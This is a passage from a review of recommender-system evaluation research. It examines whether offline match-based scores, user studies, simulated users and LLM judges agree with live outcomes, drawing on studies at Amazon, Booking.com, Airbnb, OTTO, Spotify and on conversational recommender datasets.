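People's opinions of a list also depend on how many of the items they already know. In *Item familiarity as a possible confounding factor in user-centric recommender systems evaluation* (Jannach, Lerche and Jugovac, 2015), 96 paid online workers each rated at least 15 films and then assessed ten recommendations from one of five algorithms. Offline, all the personalised algorithms had higher precision than a list of the most popular films, and Funk-SVD, a form of matrix factorisation, was slightly ahead of the rest. Participants thought the popular list matched their tastes best and put Funk-SVD near the bottom. The difference between Funk-SVD and the popular list was significant, even though each algorithm had only about 20 participants.

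The participants knew nearly all of the films on the popular list, while Funk-SVD recommended some obscure ones. They gave lower ratings to films they didn't know, even though Funk-SVD's recommendations had higher average ratings on MovieLens than the popular films did. Jannach and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have overestimated how much these people would like the films, or that the participants may have been cautious about rating films they had not seen. If they were cautious, a user study can underrate a recommender that is good at finding new things, which is also a common complaint about evaluations based on logs.

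Other studies found the same dislike of unfamiliar items. Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues (2014), in *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms*, asked people to compare film lists from three common algorithms. Jannach and colleagues report that people were less satisfied with lists that seemed more novel. In the study of video games, participants found the BPR++ list the most novel and ranked it last.

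Users may already know games that are less popular. The games that SimilarGames recommended had an average of 346 owners in the Steam data, compared with 697 for BPR++, so a novelty score based only on popularity would have rated SimilarGames as more novel. But participants already knew many of the games it recommended, perhaps because they resembled games the participants owned.

The popular list came first with the online workers but 19th out of 22 with the MovieLens enthusiasts. The two groups answered different questions. The workers said whether the films matched their tastes, and a film they had seen and enjoyed was a good match. The enthusiasts said which films they would like to watch, after Smucker and Chamani had removed the ones each person had already rated. Someone who has rated 849 films has probably chosen not to see the popular films that remain.

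Which recommender is best can even depend on which of the enthusiasts' answers one uses. One of the 22 recommenders was the best at finding films that participants had never heard of but wanted to watch. When Smucker and Chamani counted interest in all films, familiar or not, the same recommender came last.

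## Do match-based scores predict results with live users?

Dense feedback shows whether a score agrees with people's reactions to items, but a company choosing between two versions of its recommender usually wants to know whether the version with the higher offline score will get more clicks or sales from customers. (Whether clicks and sales reflect what those customers want is a separate question.) Two large companies have published results that seem to conflict. At Amazon, an offline score identified the better of two product rankings 94% of the time, while at Booking.com, a model's offline improvement had no clear relationship to its effect on the business.

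### Interleaving

Amazon's reference measure was interleaving, a live experiment that merges the results of two rankers into one list and records which ranker's items people choose. This lets the same person choose between both rankers' suggestions, whereas an A/B test compares different groups of people, whose differences add noise.

*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes Airbnb's version of interleaving. Suppose the current ranker lists homes A, B, C, D and E, while a new one lists B, C, A, F and G. A coin flip puts the current ranker first. Each ranker adds its top home, so A and B become the first pair. The next unused home is C for both rankers, so C joins the list without earning credit for either. The next pair is D and F, and the guest sees A, B, C, D, F. Booking B or F counts as a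 win for the new ranker, and booking A or D for the current one. Each ranker is equally likely to get the higher place in a pair, so a guest who clicked at random would favour neither.

Interleaving at Airbnb needed about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test. When engineers tested a deliberately bad ranker that moved a random home to the top, interleaving detected the harm with one day of data from a fraction of the traffic, while the A/B test took weeks.

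Across 29 comparisons, interleaving and A/B tests favoured the same ranker 82% of the time, and their estimates of the effect on bookings had a correlation of 0.6. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, but Zhang and colleagues also found a systematic cause. One new ranker gave up a little booking probability to serve a second goal. Guests who saw only its results booked as often as before. When interleaving merged its results with the current ranker's, guests chose the current ranker's more attractive homes instead, so interleaving showed a loss that the A/B test did not.

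### Product search at Amazon

Wang and colleagues replayed about two million real searches to compute offline scores for each ranker, then compared the scores with the number of units customers bought in interleaving experiments. The table shows how often each kind of score, computed on the top ten products, was higher for the ranker that sold more units. "Unweighted" scores give every position equal credit, as precision does.

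| Offline score | All 114 pairs | 101 pairs with a significant live difference |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG, credit for purchases | 94% | 97% |
| Unweighted, credit for purchases | 92% to 93% | 97% |
| nDCG, credit for purchase probability | 73% to 75% | 77% to 78% |
| Unweighted, credit for purchase probability | 71% to 73% | 74% to 77% |

The choice of label mattered far more than the formula. With purchases as the label, nDCG was right for 98 of the 101 pairs with a clear winner, and for nine of the other 13. It was therefore wrong more often on close pairs, where the live result is also less certain.

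Purchase probability's worse result is surprising, because this label should suffer less from exposure bias than a count of purchases. It divides a product's purchases by the number of times customers saw it, after adjusting for the lower visibility of products further down the page. Noise may be one reason it did worse. If customers see one pair of shoes 1,000 times and buy it 50 times, its purchase probability is 5%. Another pair that they see ten times and buy once gets 10%, or twice the credit, because of a single sale. The label is also the same for everyone who types a given query, so a ranker gets no extra credit for predicting which shoes a particular customer will buy.

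The 94% figure measures nDCG's agreement with interleaving, and its agreement with A/B tests may be lower. If interleaving agreed with A/B tests 82% of the time at Amazon, as it did at Airbnb, and the two kinds of error were independent, nDCG would agree with an A/B test about 0.94 × 0.82 + 0.06 × 0.18 = 78% of the time. This estimate is rough because Amazon used an older version of interleaving, which can be biased when two lists are nearly identical.

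### Booking.com's missing correlation

Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019), in *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, looked at what happened when Booking.com replaced a model that had already proved its value in a live experiment. For each replacement, they compared the relative change in the offline score with the relative change in a business measure, such as the share of visitors who book. The offline score was reciprocal rank for models that rank items and AUC for models that classify them. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.)

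Bernardi and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of −0.1 between match-based scores and results with live users. Their 23 comparisons, covering 46 models, give a 90% interval of roughly −0.44 to 0.26. A strong positive relationship is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is possible.

This conflicts with the Amazon result less than it seems to, because Amazon tested only which ranker was better, whereas Booking.com's correlation depends on the size of each improvement. If every offline gain led to a live gain of some unrelated size, the correlation would be about zero even though the offline score always picked the better model. Booking.com also combined different products and different kinds of model. A 1% gain in AUC may improve live results much more for one task than for another, which would weaken the correlation even if the score predicted them well within each task.

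The tasks were different too. Someone who searches Amazon for "size 9 running shoes" has stated most of what they want. Booking.com's customers give little information about the trip they want, and many book only once or twice a year, so its models have to infer their tastes. Some of the models predict things only loosely connected to a booking, such as whether a traveller is flexible about dates. A more accurate prediction of flexibility helps only if the website uses it well. Amazon's best offline scores, by contrast, gave credit for purchases, which were also the outcome measured with live users.

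### Saturation and other limits

Bernardi and colleagues suggest several reasons why a more accurate model may not increase bookings. One is value saturation, where earlier models have already captured most of the available benefit. If nearly everyone who could be persuaded to book already does, even a perfect model would add few bookings.

Another reason is that an improved model often makes the same decision as the old one. *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Motohashi, 2019), a set of slides about the work, gives an example in which the old model is right 80% of the time. The new model corrects half of the old one's errors but makes new errors in 5% of cases, so its accuracy is 85% and the two models disagree in only 15% of cases. If a correct prediction raises a visitor's chance of booking by two percentage points, the new model raises the overall booking rate by only 0.05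 × 2 = 0.1 points, which would take a very large A/B test to detect.

More accurate predictions can also have drawbacks that offline tests don't measure. When Booking.com deliberately increased its website's response time by about 30%, the booking rate fell by about 0.5%. The delay from a complex model could easily reduce bookings by more than its accuracy increases them. Bernardi and colleagues also describe an "uncanny valley" in which people react badly to predictions that seem to know too much about them. A model may also become very good at attracting clicks that don't lead to bookings.

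### Clicks against orders at OTTO

An experiment at OTTO, a German online shop, measured this trade-off between clicks and purchases directly. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, trained one model to predict both which product a visitor would click next and whether the visitor would order it. An adjustable setting controls how much weight the model gives to each goal. For two weeks in 2024, the shop randomly assigned its users to five values of this setting, with about 5.3 million impressions for each.

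The offline score for clicks was Recall@20. For orders, Wilm and Normann introduced a metric called order density:

OD@20 = (test clicks in the top 20 that led to an order) / (test clicks in the top 20)

Suppose the test data contains 1,000 clicks. At one setting, the model includes 400 of the clicked products in its top 20 suggestions, and visitors ordered 20 of those products. At another setting, it includes 500, and visitors ordered 22 of those.

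| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| OD@20 | 0.050 | 0.044 |
| Recall@20 × OD@20 | 0.020 | 0.022 |

The second setting finds products that are less likely to lead to an order, but it finds enough of them to produce more orders overall. Multiplying the two metrics gives the number of ordered products found per test click. Since the test data is the same for every setting, this number ranks the settings exactly as recall would if it counted only ordered products. It is therefore close to Amazon's approach of giving credit for purchases.

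In the live experiment, a 1% increase in Recall@20 was associated with about 0.9% more clicks per impression but 0.2% fewer purchases per click. The shop still sold more units because the extra clicks outweighed the lower purchase rate. Recall multiplied by order density predicted units sold, with a coefficient of 0.76 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.97). Order density predicted purchases per click much less precisely, with a coefficient of 1.26 (0.33 to 2.19).

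These intervals make the evidence look stronger than it is. Millions of impressions give a precise click rate for each setting, but every impression at a given setting has the same offline score, so the regression relies on only five distinct values of each metric. All five settings also come from a single model with one adjustable weight. Anything else that changes steadily with that weight, such as the average price of the recommended products, would have predicted clicks and purchases too. The experiment is good evidence about how to adjust this model, but it can't show whether recall scores would correctly rank it against a different model.

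### A small travel agency

Offline and live tests are both harder for small companies, which have less data. *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce* (Peska and Vojtas, 2018) tested 800 variants of a recommender for a Czech travel agency. The offline metrics ranked the variants so differently that 547 were on the Pareto front, meaning no other variant matched or beat them on every metric. The researchers chose 12 for a month-long live test, mostly variants that were among the best or worst on some metric.

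For users who had looked at only one or two tours before, variants with better AUC, reciprocal rank and nDCG generally got more clicks. This relationship mostly disappeared for users with a longer history, perhaps partly because regular visitors already know how to find tours themselves. The test also recorded only 928 clicks from 4,287 users, or about 77 clicks per variant. Random variation would change a count of 77 by about 11%, and the counts for each group of users were smaller still.

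Two variants that recommended tours with similar attributes to those a user had viewed scored almost the same offline, with nDCG on the top 100 of 0.214 and 0.215. But among newer users, the first got clicks on 1.18% of its recommendations and the second on only 0.66%. The first could recommend tours that the user had already seen, while the second generally avoided them. They also combined a user's past visits differently, so we can't be sure that the repeated tours caused the gap. But people planning a holiday often return to the same option several times, so a link back to it may be useful.

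Peska and Vojtas then used the results to predict which of the 800 variants would get the most clicks. In a second live test, their predicted winner had a click rate of 0.69%, and the best of the original variants in the test had 0.77%. The difference was within the margin of error. They concluded that offline results can identify good candidates but probably not the best one.

### News that readers would find anyway

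The clearest reversal of offline results with live users comes from the Swiss news website swissinfo.ch. In *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch*, Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014) found that recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy offline and the worst live. A method that adapted to each reader during the visit increased the click-through rate by up to 35%.

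Recommending popular stories produces many matches in offline tests, but readers find these stories without a recommender, often on the front page, so they have little reason to click on a recommendation for them. Better data on what readers like would not solve this problem, because a reader may like a story and still have no use for the recommendation.

*Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics* (Maksai, Garcin and Faltings, 2015) combines accuracy with diversity, coverage and serendipity to predict click-through rates. On two of its three datasets, accuracy alone gave worse predictions than assuming a constant rate. On the swissinfo.ch data, the typical error was 0.050 percentage points with accuracy alone, 0.046 with a constant rate and 0.020 with all four kinds of metric.

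These predictions followed each algorithm's click-through rate over time and did not test whether the formula could rank a new algorithm. The best weights also varied between websites and algorithms, and Maksai and colleagues found no formula that worked everywhere. A news site would need live data to find its own weights before the formula could replace some of its later live tests.

### A simulation without exposure bias

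In a simulation, researchers can remove exposure bias and see what problems remain. Krauth, Dean and colleagues tested 11 recommenders in six simulated environments for *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020). They chose the initial ratings uniformly at random, so popular items had no advantage in the offline data. They then let each recommender interact with simulated users, retrained it on the new ratings, and recorded the average rating of the items it recommended.

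Recommenders with a higher nDCG generally got higher ratings in all six environments. This suggests that offline scores can predict live results well when the data is a fair sample and the live outcome is the same kind of rating. But beyond a certain point, a better nDCG made little difference to the average rating, similar to the saturation at Booking.com. Once a system reliably finds items that a user would rate close to five stars, the average rating has little room to rise.

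Some recommenders still did better or worse than their offline scores implied. One neural network, AutoRec, was barely better than random recommendations at first but quickly caught up with the best systems after learning from ratings of its own recommendations. In a simulation where users grew to like topics they saw often, a list of the highest-rated items did much better than random recommendations, although the two had almost the same nDCG offline. The list did better partly because seeing its items made users like those topics more. Real users are more complicated than these simulated ones, so the results are more useful for identifying possible problems than for estimating how common they are.

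### When an offline score has predicted a live result

Offline scores have predicted live results best when the held-out data and the live outcome record the same kind of event, as with purchases at Amazon and ratings in the simulation. OTTO's results suggest the same. It also helps if the company has checked the score against earlier changes to the same system. *Balancing Trial and Reorder*, a 2026 account of a food and shopping delivery service, reports that offline gains in reciprocal rank had consistently led to live improvements with two earlier rankers. The service's new ranker did well offline, and its first version increased orders from shops new to the customer by 5.5% and the overall order rate by 0.16%. A later version also reduced advertising revenue by 0.43%, which reciprocal rank could not have predicted.

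The offline test should resemble the live task as closely as possible. Engineers on LinkedIn's feed found that testing a model on only a sample of the posts that members had ignored inflated its AUC and made the AUC a worse guide to live results. According to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), they also compared offline and live scores for the same sessions, and the differences revealed many bugs in the live software. Some gaps between offline and live results may therefore come from engineering faults rather than from the metric.

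Other parts of a system can also shrink an improvement before it reaches the user. *PAIR* (2026) describes a new method for selecting candidates for LinkedIn's recommendations of people. The method increased the click-through rate by 7.5%, which was less than the offline gain. A separate ranker, which had not changed, still decided which candidates to show.

Estimating what a recommendation adds is better than counting matches when people might find the item anyway. Netflix did this for rows of titles on its home page, using the probability that the system would show each row. To check the estimates, it ran 11 A/B tests that removed rows and measured how much engagement fell. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) reports an R² of 0.82, meaning the offline estimates explained 82% of the variation in the live results. With only 11 tests, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.45 to 0.95.

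Using more offline tests does not necessarily help. GitHub, whose Copilot tool suggests code rather than films or products, compared five offline benchmarks with the results of A/B tests on 20 candidate models. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) found that none of the associations it plotted were statistically significant after correction for the number of metrics tried. Twenty models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the comparison did not give GitHub a validated way to rank its models offline.

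Nearly all of this evidence concerns systems that had already passed an offline test. For example, the online shop in *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (2026) selects models by nDCG@8 and judges their live performance with A/B tests. The evidence is therefore a poor guide to how models with low offline scores would do with live users.

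## Do match-based scores work for recommenders that hold a conversation?

A conversational recommender asks people what they want and suggests items during a chat. Someone might ask for something funny, turn down the first film because they have seen it, and settle on the third. Ordinary logs of plays and purchases don't record such exchanges, so researchers test these systems on collections of written dialogues. The most widely used is ReDial, which has 10,006 dialogues about films. Another, OpenDialKG, has 13,802 and also covers books, sports and music.

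### Cutting off a recorded dialogue

*Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) describes the usual test. The researcher cuts off a recorded dialogue after one of the user's messages and gives the system everything up to that point. The system writes the next message and recommends some items. The researcher compares these items with the ones in the recorded reply, usually by recall, and may also compare the wording. The score is an average over many such cuts.

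In ReDial, more than 80% of these comparisons have only one correct item. Wang, Tang and colleagues give an example in *Rethinking the Evaluation for Conversational Recommendation* (2023), in which someone asks for films for a night with friends. ChatGPT suggested ten, including *The Hangover*, *Bridesmaids* and *Superbad*. It scored zero because the recorded answer was *Black Panther*, although nothing in the request pointed to a superhero film. The recorded answer here is a film that another person thought of suggesting, whereas a held-out film in an ordinary log is at least one that the user chose.

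The user in a recorded dialogue also can't respond to what the system says. In another example, a user says they like comedies. The recorded reply names two straight away, while ChatGPT asks about favourite films and actors. The question is reasonable, but it counts as a failure because the record contains no answer to it. Wang and colleagues examined 100 of ChatGPT's failures and found that 36% were clarifying questions. In a separate sample of 100 failures from very short dialogues, annotators judged the user's preference ambiguous in 51%.

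Some match-based scores are too high. Bernard and Balog note that the correct item is sometimes one the dialogue has already mentioned, so a system can score a match by repeating it.

Scores on ReDial are very low because each comparison has only one correct film. The best system that Wang and colleagues tested put the right film first 5.6% of the time. Researchers therefore often report recall@50 as well, which separates the systems better. Bernard and Balog object that people in a chat expect a few well-chosen suggestions, so a film in 40th place is little use to them.

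### Matching the words

BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the word sequences that a reply shares with the recorded reply. If the recorded reply is "You should watch The Hangover", then "You should avoid The Hangover" shares four of its five words and two of its four word pairs, which gives √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63. "Try Superbad tonight" shares no words and scores 0. The standard version also counts sequences of three and four words, and it penalises replies that are too short.

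Zhang and Balog (2020), in *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation*, say that scores based on word overlap correlate very poorly with human judgements of dialogue because two good replies may share no words. This is less of a problem in translation, where two good versions often share many words because both have to keep the meaning of the original.

Scoring items and wording separately creates a further problem, which Chen, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via Large Language Models*. If one system has higher recall and another has higher BLEU, the scores don't show which is better overall.

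### Recall against users' votes

*CRS Arena* (Bernard, Joko and colleagues, 2025) compared recall with users' opinions of the systems. Visitors to a project website chatted with two anonymous film recommenders, one after the other. They marked each conversation as satisfying or frustrating, then voted for one system or declared a draw. The site collected 474 conversations and 185 votes from members of the public and paid workers.

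The votes determined each system's Elo rating, a type of score that comes from chess. Every system starts with 1,000 points, and each comparison moves points from the loser to the winner. It moves 8 points if the two had equal ratings, and more if the winner had the lower rating.

Eight of the nine systems had published recall scores. Among these, the Spearman correlation between recall@10 and the Elo ratings was −0.24, so systems with higher recall tended to do slightly worse with users. Giving the two systems that tied for first place the same rank changes the correlation to −0.18. With only eight systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

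The votes are also noisy. The Elo rankings from the public and from the paid workers correlated at 0.70, and one ChatGPT-based system satisfied 59% of the public but only 29% of the workers. Some users complained about slow replies, which were probably due in part to the website's modest hardware. Even a perfect measure of recommendation quality would therefore not have fully matched these ratings.

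### Reward and cost

Bernard and Balog used 467 of these dialogues to look for a better metric. They define the utility of a conversation as what the user gains divided by what it costs them:

utility = R / C = Σ αᵢrᵢ / Σ βⱼcⱼ

Each rᵢ is a kind of reward, such as a relevant suggestion or a pleasant surprise, with weight αᵢ. Each cⱼ is a kind of cost, such as the number of turns or the waiting time, with weight βⱼ. They tested simple versions with one reward and at most one cost, so they did not have to choose any weights.

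The version that did best divides the number of recommendations the user accepts by the number of turns in the dialogue. A five-turn conversation in which the user accepts one film scores 0.2, while a 20-turn conversation with two accepted films scores 0.1. Success rate, an older metric, scores both conversations the same because each contains at least one accepted film.

The table compares each metric's ranking of the systems with the ranking by the share of users who said they were satisfied.

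| Metric | What it measures | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | Matches with recorded dialogues | 0.07 | 15 of 28 |
| Successful round ratio | Share of rounds of recommendations that end in acceptance | 0.32 | 22 of 36 |
| Success rate | Share of dialogues with an accepted recommendation | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| Reward per dialogue length | Accepted recommendations per turn | 0.78 | 32 of 36 |

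Users can accept a system's recommendations and still be dissatisfied with it. CRB-CRS, which adapts replies from a stock of existing ones, came fourth on accepted recommendations per turn but seventh on satisfaction. Some users said it made relevant suggestions but was slow, stubborn and prone to misunderstanding them.

### How strong is this evidence?

The recall scores in both studies come from Wang and colleagues, who tested half of the systems on ReDial and half on OpenDialKG. Recall@1 was between 0.23 and 0.31 on OpenDialKG and between 0.03 and 0.05 on ReDial, because OpenDialKG is a much easier test. Every system tested on OpenDialKG therefore ranks above every system tested on ReDial, but users mostly preferred the ReDial versions.

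Recall@1 agrees with satisfaction in 9 of 12 pairs of systems scored on the same test set, but in only 6 of 16 pairs scored on different test sets. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from comparing scores that aren't comparable. Nine of 12 could easily be luck, so this doesn't show that recall works, but the tau of 0.07 is only weak evidence that it fails.

The comparison also favours the new metrics. Bernard and Balog computed them from the same conversations in which users reported their satisfaction, but computed recall from other people's dialogues. If a system happened to get easy requests on the website, both acceptance and satisfaction would rise, while recall would stay the same. A fairer test would use one set of conversations to compute the metric and another to measure satisfaction.

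The language model Mistral NeMo classified which messages accepted a recommendation. In a check against dialogues labelled by hand, only 61% of its acceptance labels were correct. Random errors would tend to weaken the correlation with satisfaction. But if the model labelled friendly remarks as acceptances, the errors could have strengthened the correlation, because satisfied users are probably friendlier.

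With nine systems, tau has to reach about 0.56 to be distinguishable from chance, and the values for success rate and accepted recommendations per turn both do. But the nine systems use only five designs, four of which appear in two versions. Each of the five least popular systems satisfied at most about five users, so one or two more satisfied users could have changed their order.

Bernard and Balog also chose the best metric using the same dialogues on which they report its tau. Its lead over success rate depends on two of the 36 pairs of systems. They repeated the analysis with only the four most popular systems and got a tau of 1, but a random ordering of four systems has a 1 in 24 chance of being completely right.

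A second study of the same dialogues shows how easily a high correlation can arise with so few systems. In *FACE*, Joko and Hasibi (2025) had 109 paid workers read the conversations and rate them on seven aspects, such as relevance and overall impression. Recall@10 had a Spearman correlation of only 0.06 with these ratings, though the study again relied on the published recall scores. Distinct-3, which measures how rarely a system repeats the same three-word sequences, had a correlation of 0.80. It doesn't measure whether a film suits someone, and its correlation was probably high because the better systems here also used more varied language.

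The workers' ratings are a questionable reference too, since a reader can't see how the user felt. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) asked people who had shopped for clothes with a chatbot how satisfied they were at each turn, then asked outside raters to judge the same conversations. The two sets of ratings agreed only weakly (Kendall's tau of about 0.16). *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, 2026) found a strong halo effect, in which outside raters tend to let one overall impression determine their scores on many qualities.

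### Simulated users

Metrics based on acceptance require someone to talk to the system. Paying people to do this for every new version is expensive, so researchers have built simulated users, which are programs that play the user's part.

The older kind of simulator follows rules. The simulated user has a goal, such as finding a 2016 film with Nicole Kidman and learning its plot, director and rating, and an agenda, which is a stack of things to say. If the system responds appropriately, the simulator moves on to the next item. If not, it replaces the last request with another that serves the same goal. The newer kind uses a language model to write the user's next message, based on the goal and the conversation so far.

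Zhang and Balog tested three versions of a rule-based simulator on three film chatbots. Their first metric was a reward score that gives points for the functions a chatbot supports and subtracts one point for each turn the user takes. On this score, all three versions ranked the chatbots in the same order as real users did. On a second metric, the share of turns with an appropriate response, two of the three versions matched the real users' order.

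This was an encouraging start, but a random guess has a 1 in 6 chance of ordering three chatbots correctly. The simulators had also learned how users behave from 25 real conversations with each of those chatbots. A developer with a new chatbot would not have such conversations yet.

Bernard and Balog ran a harder test, with nine systems. They generated 200 conversations between each simulator and each system, except for one combination that failed, and counted accepted recommendations per turn. Kendall's tau between this measure and real users' satisfaction was 0.14 for the rule-based simulator and 0.37 for the language-model simulator, and neither is distinguishable from chance.

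Even the better result depends on the two ChatGPT-based recommenders, which the language model correctly put first. Pairs that include them account for 15 of the 24 it ordered correctly. Among the other seven systems, it ordered only 9 of 21 pairs correctly, no better than guessing. The rule-based simulator gave its highest score to the system that real users liked least, while the language model gave that system zero.

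The language model's scores differed from real users' scores by an average of 0.015, compared with 0.107 for the rule-based simulator. But the real users' scores ranged only from 0.004 to 0.037, so a difference of 0.015 is nearly half the range.

Bernard and Balog suggest that the language model could still be useful for comparing versions of the same system, but their scores give little support for this. Four designs appeared in two versions each, and the model picked the version that users found more satisfying for only two of the four designs.

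Bernard and Balog warn that the choice of simulator can change the conclusions, so people still need to check the results. They would need to do so even if simulators agreed. *RecUserSim* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that its simulator gives consistent ratings across different underlying language models. This is evidence of reliability, but different language models may make the same errors about what users like.

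### Simulators that know the answer

Some simulators make the test too easy by revealing the correct item. Wang and colleagues told their simulator which film was the target. It answered questions by describing that film and accepted a recommendation only if the film was among those recommended. ChatGPT's recall@10 on ReDial rose from 0.174 with recorded dialogues to 0.440 after up to five rounds of free conversation.

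Some of this improvement is probably real, because ChatGPT could now ask questions and get answers. But *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (2024) notes that simulated users given a target item drop hints about it. A real person who wants "something good for tonight" can't give such hints, because they don't have a particular film in mind yet.

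Wang and colleagues also checked their simulator against people. Five annotators played the user in 100 cases, and the four recommenders ranked in the same order as with the simulator. However, the annotators had the same instructions and target film as the simulator. The check therefore shows that the simulator can replace people in a guessing game, which is a different task from choosing a film to watch.

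When Joko and Hasibi compared this method with their workers' ratings of real conversations, the Spearman correlation was 0.18 for free conversation and 0.52 when the system could ask only about fixed attributes such as genre. *Stop Playing the Guessing Game!* (2025) proposes simulators that have no target and discover their preferences during the conversation. But removing the leak is not enough, because Bernard and Balog's simulators also had no target film, only a list of requirements, and they still ranked the systems poorly.

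Simulators can also give away too much about the user. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that language-model simulators copy titles from the user's history into the chat, which may give the recommender more information than a real person would. It also finds that they mention too narrow a range of items to reflect how varied real people's preferences are. Meshi and colleagues list other ways in which simulated users differ from real ones, including being unreasonably patient.

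*Concept* (2024) gives a more favourable result. Two human evaluators checked whether a simulator stuck to its stated preferences, and found that it accepted clearly unsuitable recommendations in only 7.44% of cases. But a simulator can pass this check and still accept too many recommendations. For example, if its profile lists comedy as a like and horror as a dislike, it may correctly reject a horror film but accept almost any comedy, whereas real people turn down plenty of films that fit their stated tastes.

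Simulators that learn from real conversations seem to behave more realistically. Meshi and colleagues collected 4,146 shopping conversations, about a fifth of them with a chatbot they had deliberately made unhelpful. They trained one simulator on conversations with the helpful chatbot and gave another simulator examples of them. When these simulators first talked to the unhelpful chatbot, they showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, as real shoppers did. A simulator given only written instructions adapted less realistically.

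None of the simulators could pass for a person. A trained classifier distinguished their conversations from human ones with 99% accuracy, and even a simple program using only words and word pairs reached 92%. This may not matter if simulators still rank systems as people do. Meshi and colleagues showed that trained simulators can react in the right direction when a chatbot is deliberately made bad, but developers usually have to choose between two reasonably good versions.

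## Can a language model judge recommendations in the user's place?

An LLM judge is a large language model that rates recommendations in place of a user. Its task is easier than a simulated dialogue partner's, because it only has to judge an item or a list. It can also judge anything that has a description, including items no user has seen, so a good recommendation doesn't have to count as a failure just because it is missing from the log. Only a few studies have tested whether these judgments match what users think.

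### From a history to a score

The researcher gives a language model a person's history and asks for a short profile of their tastes. For a podcast listener, the profile might mention that they finish long interviews about space and give up on unscripted chat. The model then uses the profile to give a yes-or-no answer about one recommended episode, based on its description, or to choose between lists from two recommenders. The choices between lists give the share of users for whom each recommender wins. The yes-or-no answers replace matches in the usual formulas.

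Suppose the judge approves the first and third of five episodes. The share approved, which Que and colleagues call recall, is 2/5 = 0.4. The DCG is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the ideal list has the same two episodes at the top, its DCG is 1.63, so nDCG is 0.92. On this definition, a list gets a perfect nDCG even if the judge approves only the first of the five episodes. nDCG therefore measures how well the list orders the approved episodes rather than how many there are.

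Judging recommendations is harder than judging search results. Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* that, unlike someone entering a search query, a recommender's user hasn't said what they are looking for. The user's profile is a guess at what they would have asked for.

### Podcast listeners at Spotify

Fabbri and colleagues, who work at Spotify, compared GPT-4.1's judgments of recommendations with those of 47 listeners. The model first wrote a profile of each listener from 90 days of listening history. Each listener saw three episodes from each of two recommenders, with descriptions and audio clips. They rated how well each episode fitted their interests, for a total of 277 ratings, and said which recommender suited them better. Listeners gave these opinions before hearing the full episodes.

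For single episodes, the judge's AUC was 0.64, where guessing gets 0.5. Its verdict matched the listener's in 75% of cases, but approving every episode may have done almost as well. If the AUC was calculated from the yes-or-no verdicts, the published figures are consistent with listeners liking about 72% of the episodes, in which case a judge that approved everything would be right 72% of the time.

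The judge agreed with 31 of the 47 listeners (66%; Wilson interval 52% to 78%) about which recommender was better. The lower end of the interval is close to chance, and even at the upper end the judge would be wrong about more than one listener in five, although Fabbri and colleagues write that it matched human judgements with "high fidelity".

Part of the disagreement comes from ties. Eight listeners had no preference between the recommenders, but the judge declared only one tie. If that tie was for one of these eight listeners, the judge agreed with 30 of the 39 listeners who did have a preference, or 77% (interval 62% to 87%). This is more encouraging, but it measures agreement about individual listeners, and with only two recommenders, the study can't show whether the judge would rank a set of systems correctly.

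The study also tested a simpler method, embedding similarity, against the same listeners. This method computed the cosine between the embeddings of a listener's profile and an episode's description, and counted the episode as a good fit if the cosine was above 0.5. It did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49, and it agreed with 51% of listeners about which recommender was better (interval 37% to 65%). A different cut-off might have helped, and the result may not apply to comparisons between two items. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a high cosine means a person will like something.

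Giving the judge the full listening history instead of the profile made little difference. The AUC was 0.65, and the judge agreed with two fewer listeners about which recommender was better.

### Ranking recommenders on KuaiRec and Coat

Que and colleagues tested whether a judge ranks recommenders correctly. They based the reference ranking on the fuller feedback in KuaiRec, where users reacted to nearly every video in a set, and in Coat, where shoppers rated 16 random coats. They counted a video as liked if the user watched it at least twice, and a coat as liked if the shopper rated it above three. They trained the recommenders on 70% of the ordinary feedback and used the rest for an ordinary offline test. The table shows how well the offline test and the judge each agreed with the reference ranking, for some of the scores.

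| Dataset and score | Tau, ordinary test | Tau, judge | Pairs in the right order, ordinary test | Pairs in the right order, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec, recall@20 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 18 of 28 | 24 of 28 |
| KuaiRec, nDCG@20 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 16 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| Coat, nDCG@3 | −0.57 | 0.64 | 6 of 28 | 23 of 28 |
| Coat, recall@10 | −0.07 | 0.21 | 13 of 28 | 17 of 28 |

The paper lists nine recommenders, but its tau values fit only a ranking of eight. Nine systems make 36 pairs, and no ranking of them without ties has a tau of 0.71. A ranking of eight that orders 24 of its 28 pairs correctly has a tau of (24 − 4) / 28 = 0.71.

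With eight systems, tau must reach about 0.64 to be distinguishable from chance. The judge reached this on six of the 12 combinations of dataset, score and list length, while the ordinary test reached it on none. The judge did better than the ordinary test on all 12, but these results are not independent, because each dataset uses the same few recommenders throughout. Seven of the nine recommenders listed are graph neural networks, so they may behave alike.

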